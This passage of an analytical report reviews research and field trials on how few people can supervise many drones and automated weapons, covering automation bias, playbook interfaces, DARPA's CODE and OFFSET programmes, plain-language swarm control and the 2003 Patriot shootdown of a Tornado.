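People with only a veto did best on questions about what was happening at the time, perhaps because they had more time to watch the screens. But they destroyed more cancelled targets than people who had the timeline, with or without suggestions. Cummings and Mitchell saw this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough independent checking. If so, these operators knew what was going on but did not use that knowledge to stop the software.

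This explanation is complicated by the fact that people who had only the text schedule and fired every weapon by hand also destroyed more cancelled targets. They may have been too busy to read the messages, while the people with a veto had time but did not check. With three people per version, the differences were not statistically significant, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

Overloaded operators also neglected some of their drones. One operator did better by concentrating on two of the four drones at a time, and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four at once, missed six targets and left a drone circling for nearly five minutes.

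### People whose only job is to approve

Requiring the operator's consent protects people on the ground only if the operator is prepared to refuse. Dunlap and colleagues built a system in which combat drones proposed a plan and the operator could accept it, reject it or suggest another. According to the Cummings and Bruni review, operators fell into "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals", and the drones destroyed more non-targets at higher levels of automation.

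*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises a series of experiments by US Air Force researchers in which people assigned tasks to simulated drones and changed their routes. In the first, people took longer to set a route when the software did most of the routing, because they spent time checking its imperfect proposals. In a later one, people with highly automated routing became complacent and missed an error after a run of correct routes. When they made more of the selections by hand, the software's reliability affected them less.

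Approval can thus take longer than doing the work, if people really check. An army that adopts an approval system to save time will save the most time when its operators have stopped checking, and it can't tell from a record of fast approvals whether an officer is skilled or complacent.

Software also does not have to be very accurate to be useful in these experiments. McCarley and Wickens reported that automation could still help people if it was right more than about 80 per cent of the time, though they warned that this threshold was far from fixed. An aid that mislabels one object in five might still help someone search a coastline, but someone using it to approve attacks would have to catch one error in every five requests to avoid striking the wrong target.

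Very accurate software creates a different problem. If it makes one mistake in a thousand requests and an officer receives 30 requests per shift, he will see a mistake about once in 33 shifts. Laboratory software is usually wrong far more often, so that the experimenters have errors to count. People who see a mistake every few minutes have a reason to stay suspicious, so these experiments may underestimate how complacent an officer would become after a month without one.

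Simple tasks allow much larger samples. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task, with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, so the results do not give an error rate for trained soldiers. They suggest that a short introduction to AI might make operators more trusting without improving their judgment, although the survey compared people with different levels of knowledge and did not train anyone.

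Experienced crews may react differently to a machine that fails. PsyPost reported on a simulator study in which fighter pilots watched four drones for errors, reported odd behaviour and chose one drone to strike a ground target. The presence of an unreliable drone did not significantly reduce the pilots' trust. The pilots may have judged each aircraft on its own record, which would be reassuring, or overlooked the failures, which would be worrying. Trust ratings alone cannot show which happened, but the pilots' choice of drone for the strike might.

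Short explanations can help people question a proposal. US Army researchers built a software agent called RoboLeader that supervises several robots and reports to one person. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, described tests in which the agent suggested new routes for a convoy of three vehicles while the operator also watched for threats on all sides of her own vehicle. A brief text giving the agent's reasons reduced misuse of the automation, but adding superfluous information made performance worse. Gaming experience, spatial ability and confidence in controlling one's attention also affected the results, so the researchers recommended fitting training and decision aids to the individual.

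### Calling a play

Approval comes after someone else has made the earlier choices. Another approach lets the person make those choices quickly. Miller, Funk and colleagues (2002), in *A playbook interface for mixed initiative control of multiple unmanned vehicle teams*, borrowed the idea from sports teams, whose players know a set of named tactics. The operator calls a play to say what she wants and can require or forbid particular ways of doing it, and the software works out the remaining details.

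Suppose the commander on the rocket-launcher patrol has a play called "block the road". She selects it and sets five limits: the stretch between two bridges, four drones, an end time of 16:00, no flights over the village, and no firing without her approval. The software might then proceed as follows:

1. It checks which drones have enough fuel to stay until 16:00.
2. It places one drone at each bridge and sends the other two along the road.
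3. It routes all four around the village.
4. When a drone detects a possible launcher, a second drone moves to view it from another side.
5. The commander receives both pictures and a request to attack.
6. If she refuses, one drone follows the vehicle and the others resume the search.

She has given one order, but she can still change the steps. She might tell the drones to search the quarry before the road, or choose which drone takes the second picture. If she changes nothing, the people who wrote the play have decided the sequence, including the useful step of getting a second view, so calling a ready-made play is closer to choosing a plan than to making one.

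Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues (2005), in *A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision*, tested plays in a simulated game of capture the flag. People supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents, using plays, waypoints they set by hand, or either as they chose. As the title indicates, flexible delegation improved system performance. The game is a reasonable test of tactics because opponents try to disrupt the player's plan, but it has no civilians and no penalty for misidentifying a robot.

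The US Air Force later built plays into a control station for mixed fleets. *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)* (2017) describes a prototype, IMPACT, in which one operator uses plays to direct different kinds of uncrewed vehicle while software allocates the vehicles, plans their routes and recommends courses of action. An operator who accepts a recommendation is again approving what the software proposes, but the proposal is now a whole plan. The problems of complacency could then return, with a single mistake affecting every vehicle in the play.

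### Changing the division of work during a mission

The best division of work between the operator and the system may change as a mission gets busier. Under adaptive automation, the system takes over tasks when it detects that the operator needs help, and hands them back later. Under adjustable automation, the operator decides when to hand over a task.

In the experiments that Ruff and Calhoun summarised, an adaptive system measured how well people performed five kinds of task and adjusted how much it helped them analyse images. People performed better with this system than with a fixed level of help, and preferred it. But the system increased help more often than it reduced it. Only poor performance led to more help, and people performed well when they had a lot of it, so the system tended to keep help at a high level, where complacency was more likely. The researchers then made it easier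 for the system to reduce help, and performance still improved.

A further test with 24 people raised doubts about the cause. The level of help changed with performance for one group and at set times for the other, and the two groups did not differ significantly. Variation by itself may have kept people alert, though an experiment this small could easily have missed a real difference.

When people chose the level of automation themselves, they were slightly better at noticing changes on a separate task and slightly slower at analysing images. Ruff and Calhoun suggested that delegating may keep a person more alert to the unexpected. Delegating also takes time, because the person has to decide who should do each job.

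When participants could adjust the level of automation, highly extraverted ones tended to let the software act unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones tended to require their consent first. An army that let officers choose the level could therefore end up with different safeguards on identical drones. It could avoid this by letting officers adjust the routing but not the rule for firing.

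Setting a different level of automation for each function can also cause delays and mistakes. People were faster when assigning work to drones and then routing them were automated to a similar degree. When the levels differed, they sometimes acted on a false belief about what the software would do. An operator therefore has to remember every setting, and a tired officer could forget which drones need approval before firing.

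Barnes and colleagues described a "contract" between the operator and the system, made before the mission, that settles some questions about who decides what. For example, a person might be able to overrule a missile-defence system until a critical moment, after which the system fires automatically. The researchers thought it might be impractical for a human to agree to each decision in a fast-changing fight. A contract does not remove that problem, but the people drawing it up have to consider it before the mission.

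### Regaining awareness after a period without contact

An operator who has delegated most of the work must catch up on the situation when something needs her decision. The experiments offer only partial evidence on how well people do this. Raja Parasuraman and colleagues tested one remedy in a flight simulator in the 1990s. Software monitored the engines while participants did other tasks, but some participants took over the monitoring for ten minutes partway through. After the software resumed, these participants caught significantly more of its errors than those who had never taken over.

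This suggests that occasional practice can restore some vigilance. The remedy suits engine monitoring better than weapons, because no commander would send real targets to a drone crew just to keep it alert. A commander could instead mix simulated requests with real ones, or have operators search for targets by hand for part of each shift.

Operators briefly lose awareness when they switch between drones, and Ruff and Calhoun tested an aid for this. An ordinary display cuts directly from one drone's camera to another's. The aid instead showed a computer-drawn view that rose to about 12,000 feet over the second drone and then descended into its camera's view. The automatic version took about seven and a half seconds, and people made better decisions about where to point the second camera. The results favoured letting the operator control the overhead view instead of automating the whole movement.

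If an officer allows 30 seconds for each approval, those seven and a half seconds are a quarter of the time. They may be useful, because a close-up of a vehicle shows little about the farm beside it. But a force that counts only completed approvals would have an incentive to remove the transition.

Neither experiment tested an operator returning to a drone after ten hours. The gap in the camera test lasted seconds, and the people in the engine test were busy with other tasks throughout. A drone may change its plan several times while the operator is away, so the operator would need to learn what it has done as well as what its sensors detect now.

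### Sparse checks and orders in ordinary language

Newer systems are designed for people who intervene rarely and at a high level. *HECTOR* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that lets one person direct a large fleet of robots. The operator can add or cancel a mission, change its deadline or priority, assign particular robots to it, and approve the teams that the software forms. In a simulation, 80 robots completed 30 tasks made up of 450 subtasks. An operator who approved each task would have made 30 decisions, compared with 450 for approving each subtask.

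Wang and colleagues wanted people to check plans because no single measure reliably predicts whether a plan will still work once it has started. But the count of completed tasks measures how well the fleet and its planning software perform, not whether the operator would have noticed a bad plan. The system is also intended for disaster relief, where a robot that goes to the wrong building usually wastes time rather than killing someone.

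*HECTOR* expresses missions in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and in what order. Ordinary language is easier to use but less exact. Suppose a commander tells her drones to search the quarry (A) and stay away from the school (B). Software could translate the order in at least two ways:

- ◇A ∧ □¬B means that the drones reach the quarry at some point and never enter the school's area.
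- ◇(A ∧ □¬B) means that they reach the quarry at some point and stay out of the school's area from then on.

A drone that flies over the school on its way to the quarry breaks the order under the first translation but not under the second. The commander almost certainly meant to keep the drones away from the school the whole time. She could catch the mistake by looking at the route on a map, but not if the software only repeats her sentence back to her. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, one written sentence starts a search by several drones, so one misreading could affect the whole group.

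Operators have reacted well to spoken orders. Ruff and Calhoun described FLEX-IT, a control station that let people move between flying a drone by hand and calling plays aloud. Nineteen drone operators saw storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments were favourable. In later 90-minute sessions, pilots and video-game players still found it promising but wanted it more flexible and easier to use.

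Such opinions have limited value. In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) interviewed 27 specialists about which tasks people and automation should do in future, but deliberately did not ask which displays the specialists preferred, because earlier research had found people's intuitions about displays unreliable. Favourable ratings show that operators might accept spoken orders. To learn whether spoken orders preserve control, researchers would have to give the software some ambiguous ones and count how many wrong plans the operators stopped.

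### Choosing the steps or approving each one

Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for flexible interaction between humans and automation*, argued that delegation can improve awareness and help people judge when to rely on the machine. This is plausible because someone who chose the steps has some idea of what should happen next and may notice when it does not. Several results fit this argument. People caught more false alarms when they had to approve actions than when they could only veto them, missed fewer routing errors when they did more of the routing, and noticed slightly more changes when they set the level of automation themselves.

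These experiments all support giving people an active part, but none compared people who chose the sequence with people who approved each strike. The capture-the-flag study comes closest to testing the choice of tactics, but it compared plays with manual control. The samples were also small, and one of the Air Force experiments had only 12 people.

A person can be "better informed" about the plan or about the target. The commander who called "block the road" knows why a drone is at the bridge and what it should do next, so she can notice that the plan has gone wrong, but she may know nothing about the tractor in front of the drone. The officer who approves the strike has seen the tractor and can notice that it is the wrong target, but he may not know that the drones never searched the quarry.

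A direct test would give planners and approvers the same four drones and introduce two kinds of error. In some missions, the software would mistake a tractor for a launcher. In others, a clinic would open inside the search area after the mission had begun. If planners caught the clinic more often and approvers caught the tractor more often, neither job could replace the other, and a force that wanted to catch both errors would have to allow time for both jobs.

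## Field trials of swarms and robotic aircraft teams

In field trials, one person supervises real aircraft and ground robots amid the wind, flat batteries and radio failures that simulations usually leave out. The trials are expensive and involve few operators, so they are poor for estimating averages. They are better for learning what takes up an operator's time when machines malfunction, and how many other people must be present for one operator to run a fleet.

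### One pilot for several Predators

In *Flying the RPA mission*, Clausen describes the crew of three in a large military drone's control station: a pilot, a sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator. If all three count, the oversight ratio is one third, and someone is in contact with the aircraft almost all the time.

In the mid-2000s the US Air Force tried to let one pilot control several aircraft with a system called Multi-Aircraft Control. The US Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties* describes four days of tests over southern Nevada, in which a single pilot controlled first two Predators and later four. The system reached operational capability in March 2006, and Dumboski (2006) reported in *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* that the first flight over Iraq had followed.

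One of the pilot's four Predators could engage a target while the other three flew near stationary targets. Each aircraft kept its own sensor operator. Four ordinary crews have four pilots and four sensor operators, so the new arrangement cut the number of pilots from four to one but the total number of people at the controls only from eight to five. The oversight ratio rose from 0.5 to 0.8 aircraft per person at the controls, or from one to four aircraft per pilot.

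Three years later, in 2009, General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force's chief of staff, said the service still flew one Predator with one crew at one control station. He called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating", according to SatNews' *Multiple "Flying Remotely By The Seat Of Their Fatigue Pants"* (2009). General Donald Hoffman told a symposium that the Air Force had one console from which a pilot could handle four Predators. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he thought sensor operators could do simple jobs, such as watching a site, and the pilot could take over for an airstrike.

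A more recent system for the larger MQ-9 drone separates the two jobs further. One pilot looks after several aircraft but hands any that receives a strike mission to a dedicated crew at another control station, according to a description of the system on UAS Vision. The high ratio of aircraft to pilots therefore applies only to watching and travelling. How many people this saves depends on how many crews the force keeps on standby, since two aircraft may find targets at the same time.

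### CODE and the loss of communications

Drones that must stay in contact with a pilot are also vulnerable to jamming. DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme aimed to reduce both the crews and the communications that existing drones needed. It would add software to aircraft that the armed forces already had. DARPA's *CODE Makes Headway on Collaborative Autonomy for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018) explains that several of these aircraft would find, track, identify and engage targets under established rules of engagement, with a single mission commander supervising the group.

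The programme's later tests took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. DARPA (2018) described a three-week series in which up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft stood in for strike aircraft. Testers cut off communications and satellite navigation for extended periods. In February 2019, six real RQ-23 Tigersharks flew with up to 14 simulated aircraft in four demonstration runs against virtual targets and threats. DARPA (2019) reported that the group achieved its objectives without communications or GPS.

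People made some of the important decisions before the link failed. The mission commander gave the aircraft their objectives, and the mission plan recorded the flight's purpose. The commander could supervise at the start of a run. Once communications failed, the aircraft followed the plan's intent "without live human direction", according to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*. They navigated, shared information, divided the objectives among themselves and reacted to threats that appeared on the way.

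The aircraft also engaged simulated targets. Army Technology reported that some were planned and others were "pop-up" targets, which appeared during the mission behind simulated air defences. A person had chosen each planned target, or at least knew about it. For pop-up targets, people had decided only what kinds of target the aircraft could attack and under what rules. If a pop-up target appeared after the link was lost, nobody could approve or veto the attack, so the mission commander had the same role as the commander in the mission run, who learned of strikes afterwards.

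The CODE trials are good evidence that a few aircraft can keep cooperating after losing contact with their supervisor, but much weaker evidence that one person can control a large armed group. Only six of the aircraft were real, so the simulated ones could not drift off course, run short of fuel or collide. The targets were also simulated. Testers chose where a radar appeared, and no civilian vehicle could unexpectedly park beside it. The trials could establish that the aircraft carried out a plan, but not whether a plan's assumptions stay true for as long as the aircraft are out of contact. The argument for control through planning depends on those assumptions staying true.

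### What an OFFSET commander could order

DARPA's OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) program experimented with much larger numbers of machines. It ran from 2017 to 2021 and aimed to give small infantry units swarms of air and ground robots for use in cities. The goal was more than 250 drones (Steinquest, 2021, *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program*). The last of six field experiments took place in November 2021 at a mock town in Fort Campbell, Tennessee (DARPA, 2021, *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment*).

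DARPA paid two teams to build complete swarms. Raytheon BBN led the one that supplied the workload measurements. Its machines were small commercial models, with drones costing about $750 to $3,900 and ground rovers about $3,600 (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*). At the final experiment the team used up to 139 real drones and 44 real rovers. Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* gives 250 as the largest number deployed over the whole project, but this team could have reached that number only by including virtual robots, which appeared on the commander's map just as real ones did.

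The person in charge, called the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset and saw the town as a model on a table. Programmers had written a library of tactics, which DARPA compared to the plays of a sports team. A commander could order robots to survey a building, cordon off an area, follow another robot, explore a building's interior, stop, or return to the launch area. For each order, the commander had three ways to say which robots should carry it out:

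- **By name**, choosing each robot individually.
- **By group**, using a label that several robots shared.
- **By default**, leaving the choice to software called the dispatcher, which picked nearby robots with suitable cameras or other equipment.

The robots then planned their own routes and tried to avoid obstacles. A drone with a low battery could swap places with a fresh one so that the task continued. If robots blocked one another and could not clear the jam themselves, the commander could "nudge" them. A nudged drone climbed, then looked for another route.

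A typical mission ran in this order:

1. Before the shift, the team wrote a plan in several phases and tried it in simulation.
2. The commander loaded the plan and sent signals that started its parts, often one district of the town at a time.
3. Robots surveyed the buildings and reported what they found.
4. The commander ordered further tactics in response, such as sending more robots to a building where an important target might be.
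5. Later phases of the plan located that target and then secured it.

The commander, the "single human" in the paper's title, was the only person who sent orders to the swarm, but other people did a good part of the work and made some of the decisions. The drones flew for only 10 to 20 minutes per battery, so people on the ground changed batteries throughout the shift. Others watched for accidents or looked after the hardware and the network. At least one colleague told the commander which plan and tactics to use, such as surveying a particular building, and the commander repeated the instructions back for confirmation.

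The second OFFSET team divided the work among five roles. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, its "swarm commander" set objectives, turned them into a plan and revised it, but did not directly command the swarm. A separate operator worked with the swarm and recommended tactics, and another role was "swarm health engineer". The two teams used the title "swarm commander" for quite different jobs, so a claim that one commander ran a swarm means little without a description of what the rest of the team did.

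Another OFFSET project eliminated orders to individual robots. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), the user draws on a touchscreen to show where the swarm should concentrate, and the rovers spread out to match the drawing. As with other orders to a whole group, the user does the same amount of work for ten rovers as for a hundred.

### Measuring the commander's workload

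Two people, identified in the paper only as SC1 and SC2, took turns as commander for the Raytheon team. Both had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the headset for three to eight hours a week. They were as well prepared to operate this swarm as anyone, so their results don't show how a newly trained soldier would do.

During 12 shifts, Adams and colleagues recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and the noise in the room. Neural networks used these readings to estimate mental, physical, listening and speaking workload. Adding a value for visual workload gave an overall score from 0 to 100, updated every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload and 25 or less as underload.

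The score never fell to the underload level. It reached overload in 377 of 12,181 usable five-second estimates (3.1 per cent), or about 31 minutes out of 17 hours. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts. Adams and colleagues concluded that one person can deploy a swarm of 100 mixed robots on real missions.

The average hides the busiest periods, which the researchers examined in detail for three shifts:

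| Shift | Robots available | Estimates in overload | Longest unbroken overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, morning | 91 real, with 30 virtual added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) | 3 min 35 s |
| 17 November, midday | Up to 81 real and 125 virtual, with repeated network failures | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) | 4 min 15 s |
| 18 November, afternoon | 140 real, with 50 virtual added later, and two commanders | 0 of 1,046 for the one commander measured | None |

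On 16 November visitors came to watch, and for the first half hour the team aimed to launch every working robot and keep as many as possible moving. The commander deployed 74 of the 91 real robots in 35 minutes and was overloaded for 16 per cent of that time. Workload peaked while the commander was trying to find out which robots were stuck above the launch area, and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been put out of action. After the visitors left, the commander was overloaded less than 5 per cent of the time. But the longest overload of the shift came in this quieter period, when the commander spent several minutes working out how many robots were still active and how many needed batteries.

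The following day is more informative because the number of robots and the difficulty of the job changed separately. The wireless network kept failing. The longest overload of the trial, four and a quarter minutes, happened while the commander was trying to send orders to just 30 virtual robots through a malfunctioning system. Half an hour later the system was running again, the same person had more than 100 virtual robots busy, and the estimates generally stayed within the normal range. This was easier than running 100 real robots, because virtual ones never block one another. When real drones took off later in gusty wind, some of the cheapest fell, and the commander had to call the rest back after losing track of their positions for a time.

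Two commanders, sitting in the same room, shared the swarm on the last afternoon, each taking one side of the town. The researchers measured the workload of one of them, who was never overloaded. They attributed this partly to the clear division of territory, but there was also less to command, because the network was down for part of the shift and many robots failed to launch. The system's log did not record which commander gave each order. This was a nuisance for the researchers, but after a real strike it would leave investigators unable to tell who had ordered it.

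### How far to trust the workload score

The score could be too high or too low. Stress raises the heart rate and quickens breathing, and Adams and colleagues thought that it had inflated the estimate of physical workload. The commander rated their own stress at the maximum shortly before the start on the visitors' day, so some of the overload that day may have been nerves.

The largest gap is visual workload. The headset had no eye tracker and no room for one, so the researchers used an average value from a model of a different task, the supervision of a single simulated aircraft. The visual score therefore could not rise when the commander had more to look at. One of the two commanders considered visual effort the largest part of the job and gave it 35 per cent of the total workload. The noise meter also failed partway through its shifts, and speech data were missing from several, so the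 researchers used estimates for those readings as well.

The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, compared with 47 for the algorithm's. During the long overload on 16 November, the commander's rating was 39 and the algorithm's was 61. People can be poor judges of their own workload, especially when they are busy, but the algorithm had never been tried outside a laboratory. It also produced its highest rate of overload, 9.5 per cent, on a rainy day when the team stayed in a hotel conference room and ran only virtual robots. The exact percentage is therefore less useful than the notes on what the commander was doing at the time.

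### Why 100 robots in Tennessee are compatible with a dozen missiles in a laboratory

Laboratory operators did well with 12 missiles and poorly with 16, while the OFFSET commander had about 100 robots. But each missile needed its own decision about where to go, whereas the OFFSET plan for 16 November launched 91 robots with eight tactics, an average of about 11 robots per tactic. Someone who follows eight groups is within the range that laboratory operators managed, however many robots are in each group.

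The advantage disappeared when the commander had to deal with robots one by one. In a discussion after the trials, one commander described feeling "red lined" when unable to trust the software to choose the robots. Real and virtual drones were mixed, and the dispatcher would assign either kind. The commander had to pick out only the virtual ones, knowing that launching a real drone by mistake could endanger the safety crew nearby. Of the jobs in the OFFSET trials, this came closest to one in which each choice could hurt someone, and the commander found it among the hardest.

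The 100 robots also did not all work at the same time. The count for 16 November was 103 different robots, including virtual ones, over a two-hour shift. At any moment some were flying, while others were stuck, waiting for a battery or out of action. In laboratory experiments, by contrast, every vehicle usually runs for the whole session.

The two kinds of study also measured success differently. Adams and colleagues measured workload and considered whether the commander could carry out the mission, rather than counting missed targets or lost vehicles. On 16 November, the mission was to keep many robots moving while visitors watched, which a person can do without knowing much about any one robot. But the commander spent minutes finding out which robots were still active, which suggests that awareness was a problem, as it was for the drone pilots in the *FleetScape* experiment.

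### Printed tags in place of people

OFFSET tested information gathering, although its scenario included enemies. Tags printed with square codes stood for everything the robots had to find, including hostile fighters, civilians, bombs and the important target. A robot read a tag's code and looked up its number in a table to learn what the tag represented. Some tags also had Bluetooth transmitters. A robot could "neutralise" a hostile one by getting close enough with the right virtual equipment, and a hostile tag could also neutralise the robot, which then had to find a medic before it could continue.

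These codes made the exercise possible with cheap cameras, but they removed the hardest part of an attack, which is deciding who is hostile. A civilian's tag never looked like a fighter's, and the tags could not show someone picking up a rifle, surrendering or driving into the area halfway through the shift. The commander only had to know where the hostile tags were. In a real street, a person or a machine would have to judge whether each person the swarm found was hostile.

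Communications in OFFSET were also easier than they would be in a war. The designers assumed that the commander would be near the fighting with a fast and reliable link. Robots often lost that link when buildings came between them and the base station, but nobody was trying to cut it. CODE tested a few aircraft under jamming and OFFSET tested a large swarm without it, so neither shows how a large swarm would perform under jamming.

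### Plain-language command in 2026

In January 2026 the Pentagon started a competition for software that would do much of the work the OFFSET commander did through a headset. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, joined the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in offering up to $100 million for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". DIU (2026) described it as technology that turns a commander's spoken, written or touch input into instructions for machines of different makes. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that each drone currently needs at least one trained operator to direct it constantly in all but the most basic tasks.

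Companies had under two weeks to apply to the competition and had to be ready to start testing within ten days of being chosen. The rounds then grew harder over about six months, and a company that failed one could not enter the next. The Navy had been running modest trials with several machines for over ten years. One used about a dozen boats in very simple manoeuvres and another used choreographed flights, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge*.

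Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led the autonomous warfare group, wanted commanders to state "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities" in plain language instead of clicking through menus. He also called the human "the ethical decision maker", who must always understand what the system is doing and why. These aims can conflict, because a menu shows commanders the options the software will act on, but after giving a spoken order they have to find out how the software interpreted it.

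The translation is therefore important even when it has no authority over weapons. A mistranslated order could misdirect every drone. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had joined two of the companies in the competition. People familiar with the work said that OpenAI's technology would only turn commanders' speech into digital instructions and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have targeting authority.

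One way to reduce this risk is to have a separate program check each instruction. *GURU*, a paper by the company MSBAI, describes a system that uses language models to interpret what people want and a rules engine that can block actions that break a hard limit. The company has used the system to coordinate teams of 200 simulated aircraft. Such a check would keep a drone out of a forbidden area, provided that someone had recorded the area correctly.

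On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced progress on the Orchestrator. The software lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles, and a Navy SEAL who works on the programme said it was meant to cut the operator's workload and give commanders more options, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The department said it would publish the competition's results once it ended. Until it does, the announcement is evidence only of what the Pentagon wants and has paid for. To allow a comparison with OFFSET or the laboratory experiments, the results would have to include the number of vehicles and the errors operators caught and missed.

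Companies make stronger claims. Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control* describes an orchestrator from Scout AI that gives each machine its task in ordinary language. When one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, the software redirects the others, plans the next steps and finally assesses the damage. A human operator remains "in the loop for supervision", a role more usually called "on the loop". This is a company's account of its own product, and it does not show how often an operator would notice a wrong step and stop it.

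### Robotic wingmen

Air forces are also developing uncrewed aircraft to fly alongside crewed fighters. Anduril, one of the companies building them for the US Air Force, planned to fly its aircraft semi-autonomously from the first flight and expected this to let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). A supervisor doesn't have to steer an aircraft that flies itself, but a successful first flight would not show how many such aircraft one person can supervise in combat.

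The number of machines a seated operator can supervise will probably be too high for a fighter pilot, who also has to fly her own aircraft. Suppose flying and fighting take up 60 per cent of her time, and her performance drops above 70 per cent. If each wingman takes another 5 per cent, she can manage two. On a quiet flight that takes up only 30 per cent of her time, she might manage eight. The ratio would be lowest in a fight, when decisions about weapons have to be made, so a trial would need to measure it then. Having a second crew member or someone in another aircraft supervise the wingmen would free the pilot's attention, but the ratio would have to include that person too.

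### Swarming attack drones

The announced system that comes closest to combining a swarm with lethal force uses an attack drone called LUCAS. The drone is about ten feet long, costs roughly $35,000 and destroys itself when it hits its target. US engineers copied the design from Iran's Shahed 136. Shield AI won a Pentagon contract to add its Hivemind software so that groups of these drones could manoeuvre together without human intervention, while a single operator controlled any decision to strike, according to Breaking Defense's *Shield AI tapped to integrate autonomous software on LUCAS drone*. The company expected to take part in an operational demonstration in the autumn of 2026.

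The LUCAS drone is more developed than its ability to swarm. US Central Command sent a squadron of LUCAS drones to the Middle East in 2025. After the first wave of strikes on Iran, it confirmed the use of a new one-way attack drone. The claims about one person supervising a coordinated group of drones came from Shield AI's press release.

A person who keeps the decision to strike might approve each target after looking at a picture of it, or approve one attack by the whole group on a list of targets. Approving each target makes her workload grow with the number of targets, while a single approval for the group could release 20 drones at objects she has barely examined. Shield AI also said that the software would shorten the time from detection to action, which would be easier to achieve with a single approval.

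The company intends the drones for places where communications are limited. If the link failed before the operator had decided on a target, and the drones attacked anyway under an earlier order, her approval would amount to an advance instruction like those the CODE aircraft followed at Yuma, but the drones would be carrying live warheads.

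## Wartime records of people approving or vetoing attacks

Armies have already fought wars with arrangements like the one planned for LUCAS, in which software finds or recommends a target and a person decides whether to strike. In 2003, American air-defence crews with the power to approve or stop a launch shot down two friendly aircraft. Israeli officers in Gaza and American officers in the 2026 campaign against Iran have since used software that helps find or sort targets. The records are patchy and often secret, but they cover decisions that killed people, which laboratory experiments cannot reproduce.

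Journalists and investigators often report how long a person spent on each approval. A very short time can rule out some checks, because nobody can read an intelligence file in 20 seconds. A longer time is weaker evidence, since the person may have spent it looking at incorrect information on a screen. It also matters whether the person could have learned anything in the time available that would have changed the decision.

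### The Tornado

In a Patriot battery, an officer identifies each target and decides whether to engage it, and an assistant fires the missile. *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of student slides from MIT, puts the officer's check at 10 to 60 seconds. The officer sees the object as a symbol on a radar screen, and the software chooses that symbol based on the object's speed, path and other features.

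At 2:48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles saw a symbol indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters, was coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew fired and killed the Tornado's two airmen.

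The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry. The inquiry found that programmers had defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly in the software, using missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. A Tornado starting its descent fitted the definition. If the crew had waited to fire, the aircraft's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it.

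The crew could therefore have learned something decisive by waiting, although the new symbol may not have appeared within the minute. Waiting also looked dangerous, because a real missile would have hit them.

Other information was out of their reach. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could contact their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio. The inquiry thought that a wider picture of the air traffic would have made them more likely to recognise the Tornado as a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's own IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, that gave the aircrew no warning. (A complete power failure would presumably have silenced the simpler form too.)

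Accounts differ on which mode the Patriot was in. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, wrote that it was semi-automatic and that the operator approved the shot, while Bertuccelli believed that both shootdowns in the war happened in automatic mode. The British inquiry had witness statements from American personnel, and its description of the crew launching the missile fits Scharre's account better. If Scharre is right, this was management by consent, and a person approved a wrong target in about the time the officer's check normally takes.

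*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" under existing rules. FlightGlobal described the operators as newly trained and the British inquiry called them fully trained, and both may be right. The inquiry criticised the content of the training, which had covered generic threats but not the particular threats from Iraq or how to recognise a false alarm.

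### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They kept their batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, described the consequences in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

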